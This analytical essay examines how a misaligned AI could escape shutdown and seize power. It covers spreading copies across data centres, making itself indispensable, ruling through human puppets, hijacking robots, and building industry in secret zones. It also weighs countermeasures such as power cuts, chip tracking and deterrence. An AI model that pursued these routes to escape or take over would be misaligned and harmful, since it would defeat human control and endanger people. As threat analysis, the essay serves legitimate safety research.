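Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could wait as long as it liked and then order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides. That answers the objection that people are too scattered to kill. However, it assumes the AI already rules, so it doesn't explain how the AI would keep running during the years when people could still cut off its electricity.

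The suicide argument is also less reassuring than it might seem. As AI Impacts accepts, it applies only to an AI that cares about the distant future, and some humans kill others knowing that they will die too. An AI could also overestimate how ready its robots were, kill everyone, and then fail a few months or years later.

### Could an AI start again from scrap?

The suicide argument assumes that an AI could not rebuild industry from what people left behind. Two participants in a forum discussion of AI takeover disagreed about this. One imagined that everyone had died, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, which ran on one chip with a solar panel and controlled two robots. The robots could collect more chips from houses and data centres, solar panels from roofs, and parts for more robots. Each new chip and panel would run another copy of the AI.

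He argued that little in this arrangement would break soon. Solar cells last about thirty years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. For $20,000, students can build a clumsy robot that vacuums and cooks. Chip factories could be much simpler than today's if cost did not matter. An AI with plenty of time could make chips by a slow, simple method that no business would choose, and fill enormous warehouses with the machines needed.

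The other participant thought the grid would fail within days and power stations within weeks or months, so the AI would have no time to build anything. He guessed that an AI that had not automated the economy beforehand would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. He expected it to have few easily accessible resources and very little computing power. When he realised that the imagined AI did not use the grid, he accepted that it could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

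So the participants still disagreed mainly about how large the first dangerous AI would be and how much power it would need. A top-end AI chip draws about 700 watts, and an ordinary solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a day and night, so running one chip continuously would take about ten panels and a bank of batteries. That is feasible for a few robots. It would be much harder if a copy of the AI needed hundreds of chips with fast connections between them, as the second participant suspected.

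The AI's equipment would also be wearing out while it built more robots. Starting with two robots and doubling the number every year, it would have 10 million after about 22 years, while the first solar panels still worked. If each doubling took five years, it would need about 110 years. Most of the panels and chips it had scavenged would have failed long before then, so it would have to learn to make new ones. Nobody knows how long each doubling would take, because nobody has built even one robot that can make another from scrap.

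The scrap scenario would be little use to an AI that has to survive while people are alive, because police could easily confiscate ten solar panels and a pile of stolen computers.

### Switching off machines that people can reach

People who discovered a misaligned AI on machines they controlled could stop the program, disconnect the network or cut the power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do that, AI systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

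Controlling the machines helps an operator only if it knows what is running on them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems without permission. OpenAI moved to contain them only after it worked out, about a week after the attack, that the agents were its own. This is some evidence that an operator can act quickly once it understands the problem, but weak evidence about an AI that is trying hard to survive.

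Governments could have the same difficulty. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer networks. Above all, the participants needed to know who was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response. A country that blamed a rival government might retaliate against it while the AI kept copying itself.

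In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures the United States could take alone, at short notice, against a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. He found none of them reliable.

- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out pulses that can damage electronics. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and worldwide coverage would probably take hundreds of explosions. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back.
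- **Shutting down the internet** would require control over many organisations, many of them abroad, and a clever AI might find other routes. It would slow the AI's spread without removing it. People would then have to hunt for the remaining copies without using the internet themselves.
- **Other AI systems** could hunt the rogue AI or use up the computers it wanted. They might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of them as well. But they could have whole data centres to work with, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

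These findings apply to a particularly strong opponent. Vermeer assumes that the AI can already function without human maintainers, is spread around the world or soon will be, and threatens the survival of the American government. He leaves out cutting the power to individual data centres and isolating parts of a network, because neither could have worldwide reach. Where people know which machines the AI is using, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better than a nuclear pulse. An AI that ran on a few known sites and depended on technicians who could stop work would be in a much weaker position than the one he studied.

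### Copies in many countries

Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI could quickly spread across any servers it could reach. Stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet.

An AI model is easier to copy than to run. Some published models consist of about a trillion numbers, which fit in a one-terabyte file. An ordinary fast connection could send that file in a little over two hours, and a cheap disk could store it. Running the model at a useful speed takes a server with about eight top-end chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars and uses as much electricity as eight or more American homes. Hidden files could survive almost anywhere, but working copies would be limited to places with such servers, and most of those places have owners, bills and staff. Smaller or more efficient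 models would remove much of this limit.

Suppose an AI runs in 100 places, and the authorities have a 95% chance of finding and closing each one. If the searches are independent, the chance that they find and close all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With ten places, it would be about 60%. Real searches would not be independent, since one discovery might reveal how to find the others, or one hostile government might protect many of them.

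Even if the search missed one copy, that copy would have lost most of what it needed to hold power. It would have to rent or steal more servers while everybody was looking for it, and it could neither run a power station nor protect the people who helped it. It could wait and try again, so people would have to keep searching for years. Spreading copies therefore helps an AI survive much more than it helps it keep power over others.

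Before anything went wrong, governments could make it harder for an AI to hide. Some proposals would treat advanced chips a little like nuclear material. Officials would monitor shipments, count the chips in each data centre, and require chips to have features that reveal their location. They would then have a list of places where a large model could run, but it would have gaps because people already smuggle chips and would continue to.

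### Threatening the country that hosts it

One government might refuse to close its data centres because it doesn't believe other governments or wants the AI's help against them. That country's borders and army would then protect the AI's machines, and other states could reach them only by sabotage or war.

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed making such threats in advance. They expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks likely to give the rival dominance or to escape human control. Sabotage could start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre and finally to bombing it. They argue that because large data centres are easy to damage, no government could count on finishing such a project, so each has reason not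 to start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

The threat targets governments, which have cities, economies and elections to worry about, so it avoids the problem of deterring an AI that might have none of these. It would work best before a takeover, while the most advanced systems depend on a few very large sites that satellites can see.

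However, governments would have to know how far a rival had got, and progress that comes from better methods may not be visible from outside. A developer could also divide the work among many sites or put them underground. A government whose data centre was bombed might treat the attack as an act of war. Each state would have to judge whether a rival's project was ambitious or about to escape control, and would have strong reason to suspect the worst. If the AI had already copied itself abroad, bombing its original data centre would do little to stop it and would destroy the best evidence of what it was.

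The threat could still matter after an escape, if other states used it to make a reluctant government disconnect the copies on its territory. That government could comply and let inspectors in to prove it. A state that thought the AI would make it dominant might refuse anyway.

### Could people afford to switch it off?

Even if people could reach every machine, they might decide that switching them off would do too much harm. Vermeer notes that factories, utilities, finance, public safety, traffic control and armed forces all depend on the internet, so shutting it down without preparation would cause massive harm. AI could become just as hard to do without, as in the example of the hospital that had come to rely on it.

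In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Hospitals postponed operations, and the airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Many of the machines could not restart on their own, so staff had to fix them in person. Most organisations were working again within days because the fix was simple and they still had the staff to do it.

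The cost of switching off AI would depend on which work it did. If it did a tenth of all work in the United States, spread evenly over the economy, turning it off would cost about $8 billion a day, slightly less than the country lost each day to Covid-19. If finding substitutes took two months, the total would be about $490 billion. That is less than 2% of a year's output, and a government that believed the AI was about to seize power should pay it. If the same amount of work included running the power grid, and no crews were left who knew how to run it, the cost could be closer to that of the month-long blackout considered earlier.

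People also would not have to give up all AI, because they could go back to an older model that had worked safely or switch to a competitor's. They would lose much less this way if the replacement were trustworthy, but it might not be in Christiano's scenario, where the most capable systems share the same flaw. Choosing the replacement would also take time that people might not have, and they would be relying on tests that the first AI had passed.

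An AI that nobody suspected could try to make itself harder to do without. It could recommend replacing the last manual controls, or advise a utility against training new operators, and each recommendation might make financial sense on its own. To limit this, a utility could regularly practise running its equipment without AI, as airline pilots practise for failures they may never meet. Vermeer recommends that governments plan and coordinate their responses with each other before a crisis, because a country acting alone at the last minute would probably fail.

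## How much ground would be enough, and when would it have to be taken?

An AI could start with one country. In a scenario from an online discussion of AI takeover, an AI takes over one country, builds an industry there that robots can run alone, and then attacks everyone else. The proposer assumed that nobody can build tiny self-copying machines and that no AI is vastly cleverer than people, because many people doubt that such machines or such an AI are possible.

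To take the country, the AI might advise a politician who wins an election, run a government's computer systems, or stage a coup. It would rule through human puppets and hide its own role. Taking every country at once would be much harder, because a method that works on a dictator may not work on a parliament. Many of its robots would be human-shaped because they would start by operating machines designed for people. The robots would then build more robots. The proposer guesses that this would take about a year and that chip factories would be the hardest part.

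The AI would be most exposed during that year. Foreign governments could see the factories and bomb them before they were finished. The AI would still depend on a few data centres and constant electricity, and other AI systems could use the delay to take over countries of their own. The proposer therefore has the AI build underground and sabotage its competitors abroad.

But the scenario also requires this industry to grow until it is comparable to the whole world economy. That would be very hard to hide, even for a government that could hide a laboratory, as Iraq did before 1991. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. An underground economy that used a tenth as much would have to get rid of 350 gigawatts of heat, equal to the electrical output of about 350 large nuclear reactors.

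Another participant thought the AI would not need secrecy, because companies would be happy to buy and sell robots that maintained data centres and to help with whatever the robots couldn't do yet. When robot businesses needed more land, they could outbid people for it, so people would be displaced in a way closer to eviction than to war.

The choice of country also matters. An AI that took North Korea would have nuclear weapons but few useful factories. Chinese companies shipped nearly all of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). An AI that took China would have the robot factories, but it would have to get past one of the world's most watchful governments and would still need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. No single country makes everything, so the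 AI would have to keep trading, and other governments could stop the trade.

### Zones that governments invite

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI might be able to stage an open coup by the end of 2027, but it doesn't try, because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it keeps giving good advice. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other, set up networks of special economic zones where an AI does the planning and most regulations don't apply. High pay attracts workers, and the AI directs them in detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

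Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. Without outside help, their economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. *AI 2027* supports this speed by noting that a car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, and that many countries converted civilian factories to war production in the Second World War. By late 2029 the zones are full, and governments allow new ones all over the world. The AI starts killing people in mid-2030, once the remaining humans are in the way of its expansion.

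If output started 2029 at a million robots a month and doubled every year, the zones would make about 32 million more by the middle of 2030. That would be enough to police a cooperative world at the usual American ratio of police to residents, but only a fifth of the number that might be needed if the world resisted. *AI 2027* doesn't make this calculation, but the result fits its ending, in which the AI kills people instead of governing them.

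Until 2030 the AI holds the zones only because governments let it. A president who changes his mind in early 2028 can probably still send soldiers in, and the workers there are still human. By 2029 he would face armies of drones. The plan therefore depends on no important leader changing their mind for a year or two, and the AI is those leaders' main adviser.

### Portugal's forts in Asia

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the first author of *AI 2027*, looked for historical cases of small forces taking over large regions. One of his three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who tried to control Indian Ocean trade by holding a few ports. An AI that held some territory, but not the whole world, would be attempting something similar.

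Albuquerque took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 with about 1,500 Portuguese soldiers and some local allies. The next year he took Malacca, on the strait between Sumatra and the Malay Peninsula, with about 1,200 men, and left a few hundred to hold it. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Portugal's Asian empire had some forty forts and trading posts between East Africa and Japan, and the historian Charles Boxer thought it probably never had more than about 10,000 able-bodied Portuguese men.

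The Portuguese also relied on local people to govern and fight. The king of Hormuz kept his throne and paid tribute, and villages around Goa went on running their own affairs. Indian soldiers and sailors served alongside the Portuguese.

Warships extended the power of the forts. Portuguese captains required merchants to buy a pass, called a *cartaz*, and to pay customs at a Portuguese port, and they could seize ships that had no pass. A commenter on the essay quotes the military historian Bret Devereaux, who writes that the system worked only because no other ships in the region could beat Portuguese warships. Ships also supplied the forts, so a garrison cut off by land could still get food. Another commenter on AI Impacts estimates that one ship could carry as much as 4,000 horses.

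Portugal kept its forts at Hormuz until 1622, Malacca until 1641 and Goa until 1961, but it failed to control the trade. In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and withdrew after his soldiers' scaling ladders broke. Portugal never held the city for long. Merchants from Aceh, in northern Sumatra, avoided Malacca and shipped pepper to the Red Sea, and some Portuguese officials took bribes or traded on their own account. According to the economic historian Frederic Lane, at least as much pepper was reaching the Mediterranean through Egypt by the 1560s as before the Portuguese arrived. The essay's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513 is wrong, since he failed at Aden that year and did not yet hold Hormuz securely.

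An AI with a few well-defended sites might protect its own machines as successfully as Portugal protected Goa. But it would have much more to lose from a gap like the one at Aden. Smuggled pepper cost Portugal some of its profits, whereas a smuggled shipment of chips could help people build a rival AI. To prevent this from a few bases, an AI would also need an equivalent of Portugal's warships that could stop other people's traffic and that they could not defeat.

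### Small forces and local allies

Kokotajlo's other two cases are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Each took the emperor hostage, gave orders through him and found allies among his subjects. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors.

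Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He thinks the conquistadors had somewhat better technology and more strategic and diplomatic skill, but no overwhelming advantage. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of getting people to obey. The conqueror defeats one rival at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. If he is right, an AI could start with very little ground, provided that people joined it.

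The main objection, which Matthew Barnett raised in a comment on the essay, is that smallpox had ruined both empires. In Peru it had killed an emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered even if 90% of the population had died, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had found allies. Barnett thought a society that lost 90% of its people would lose far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody would know who was in charge. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

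Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. But he was taking ports, as Barnett pointed out, and the Portuguese did not try to rule India.

Devereaux writes that Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, and that horses, steel or disciplined formations alone would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. If so, two of Kokotajlo's three examples don't support his claim that a modest advantage is enough. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, calls such lopsided contests "exceptional outliers" and notes that armies have strong reasons to avoid repeating them. A drone swarm might easily defeat a company of today's soldiers, but soldiers who expected a swarm would equip themselves differently.

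The conquests are better evidence about holding land than about winning it. One listener at the talk assumed that, for about a generation, newly conquered land takes more soldiers from its ruler than it supplies. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés sent armies of local warriors against neighbouring states as soon as the Aztecs had fallen. Another participant added that the Spaniards kept the existing rulers and tribute systems, and treated their Tlaxcalan allies better than they treated other peoples.

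An AI might hold a country in the same way, through a favoured faction. But the Spaniards eventually betrayed their allies, which they could do because ships kept bringing more Spaniards, and for an AI the equivalent of those reinforcements would be robots.

### How long would the machines take to build?

The force ratios considered earlier give a target of roughly 25 million robots for a world that mostly cooperates and 164 million for one that resists. In the earlier example, where factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and output doubles every year, the total after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1). It passes 25 million in the twelfth year and 164 million at the very start of the fifteenth.

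Factories have already passed that starting point. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research company Counterpoint Research that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. The table starts from about 54,000, the year's total if they ship another 16,000 in the fourth.

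| Time for yearly output to double | Total passes 25 million | Total passes 164 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 1 year | 2034 | 2037 |
| 2 years | 2041 | 2046 |
| 5 years | 2056 | 2070 |

Starting with more than five times as many robots brings the dates forward by only about two and a half years, whereas changing the doubling time can move them by decades. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half of the year. If that growth continued, output would double roughly every eight months, but two figures are too few to establish a trend. Makers would have to double output about every four months from now on to reach the million robots a month that *AI 2027* imagines for the end of 2028.

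The calculation leaves out several things.

- **Breakdowns.** If every robot lasted three years and output doubled every year, seven-eighths of all the robots ever made would still be working, which hardly changes the dates. If they lasted only one year, half would be working and each target would come a year later. Breakdowns matter more when growth is slow, because new robots replace fewer of the old ones.
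- **Skill.** Most of the recent growth came from robots that serve customers or guide visitors in shops and theme parks, while Vedomosti describes their use in factories and warehouses as mostly experimental. If only a tenth of them could do a guard's job, the targets would come more than three years later at yearly doubling.
- **Other work.** An AI without human workers would need most of its robots in mines, power stations and factories. If only one in four could stand guard, it would need four times as many, or two more years.
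- **One robot for one soldier.** The sum still counts one machine as one person, although drones or fixed guns might suit many of the jobs better than a machine with legs.

The table also assumes that the AI would gain control of all the robots. They now belong to thousands of owners, mostly in China, who could switch them off or take out their batteries. An AI would have to secretly get into the software that runs them, or persuade governments to buy them and put the AI in charge.

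### What robots have captured in Ukraine

The closest test of whether machines can take ground is in Ukraine. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, describes an early experiment near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, when Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and small drones. Two later claims come from the units themselves. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken a position and captured soldiers without using infantry. Later that year its corps said that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, although people still had to service and reload it.

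On 13 April 2026 President Zelensky said that drones and ground robots alone had taken a Russian position for the first time in the war. He gave no location, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), thought the position was probably small and secondary, but that robots might take larger ones later.

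Robots now do a lot of other work near the front. Ukraine's ground robots carried out over 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs and evacuations as well as combat, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In September, Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* described operators in a command centre firing a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. Their corps wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of the year. But the robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can.

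That autumn the same corps said that an operation in northern Donetsk had regained 125 square kilometres. Robots went ahead to scout, attack and clear routes, and infantry followed, according to London Loves Business' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. Nobody has independently verified the corps's claim of more than 3,000 Russian casualties. In November Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots to attack Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Because armies seldom invent their own defeats, this account is easier to believe than the claimed victories.

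Most of these machines are also remote-controlled. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the enemy can jam a radio link, while a cable can break and limits the robot's range. A robot that drove itself across a battlefield would need a lot of onboard processing power, which would make it more expensive. Ground robots therefore save soldiers' lives without greatly reducing the number of people an army needs.

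An AI could do the operators' work itself, running as many copies as its chips allowed, but it would face the same jamming. Even if the Ukrainian claims are true, they concern taking small positions from an army and defending them. Keeping order in a town also involves talking to people and searching their homes, and nobody has reported a robot unit doing that alone.

### Ground first, ground later, or never

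If an AI needs some ground, it also matters whether it takes that ground before people oppose it. The table compares three orders of events.

| Order of events | Examples | What holds people off | How long it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground first | The one-country scenario, the zones in *AI 2027*, Karnofsky's headquarters | Secrecy or permission | Until the machines are ready |
| Leverage first, ground later | The stories by Clymer and by Yudkowsky and Soares | Threats, disease or dependence | Until the machines are ready, but with people already under attack |
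| Ground never | Rule through officials and companies | People's continued obedience | Permanently |

A plan to take ground first depends on people not acting while the AI builds, either because they don't know or because they don't mind. This is plausible over the two years in *AI 2027*, but less so over the eight to eleven years that the table gives for yearly doubling, which would include several elections and probably some accidents. The AI could shorten the wait by aiming for less. A few thousand robots guarding one site might keep out the police, but not an army.

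An AI that uses leverage first has to make it last until its robots are built. Most of the leverage considered earlier would run out too soon, since people could replace satellites within weeks and perhaps escape a shortage of rare earths within a few years. Nuclear deterrence lasts longer, as North Korea's has since 2006, so an AI that secretly ran a nuclear-armed state might build its robots in the open. But unlike North Korea, a state whose robot economy doubled every year would be outgrowing its neighbours. That would give them a reason to attack while they still could, as in Goldstein's example of an AI whose chances of winning improve with time.

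Disease could also hold people off, but it would leave fewer workers, so the time the AI had would depend on how quickly its chips and power stations failed rather than on how long people took to organise.

An AI that never takes ground avoids the visible construction that might provoke an attack. Its officials would also have less reason to fear that robots would replace them. But it would risk discovery every year. If people had a 5% chance each year of finding and removing the AI, its chance of surviving eleven years, the time needed to reach the larger target at yearly doubling, would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. Over fifty years it would fall to about 8%. The risk might decline as people got used to obeying, and building robots might raise it in the meantime, so the real comparison could be closer. But an AI that depended on human engineers would still be at risk in the fiftieth year, because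 the engineers could turn off the power.
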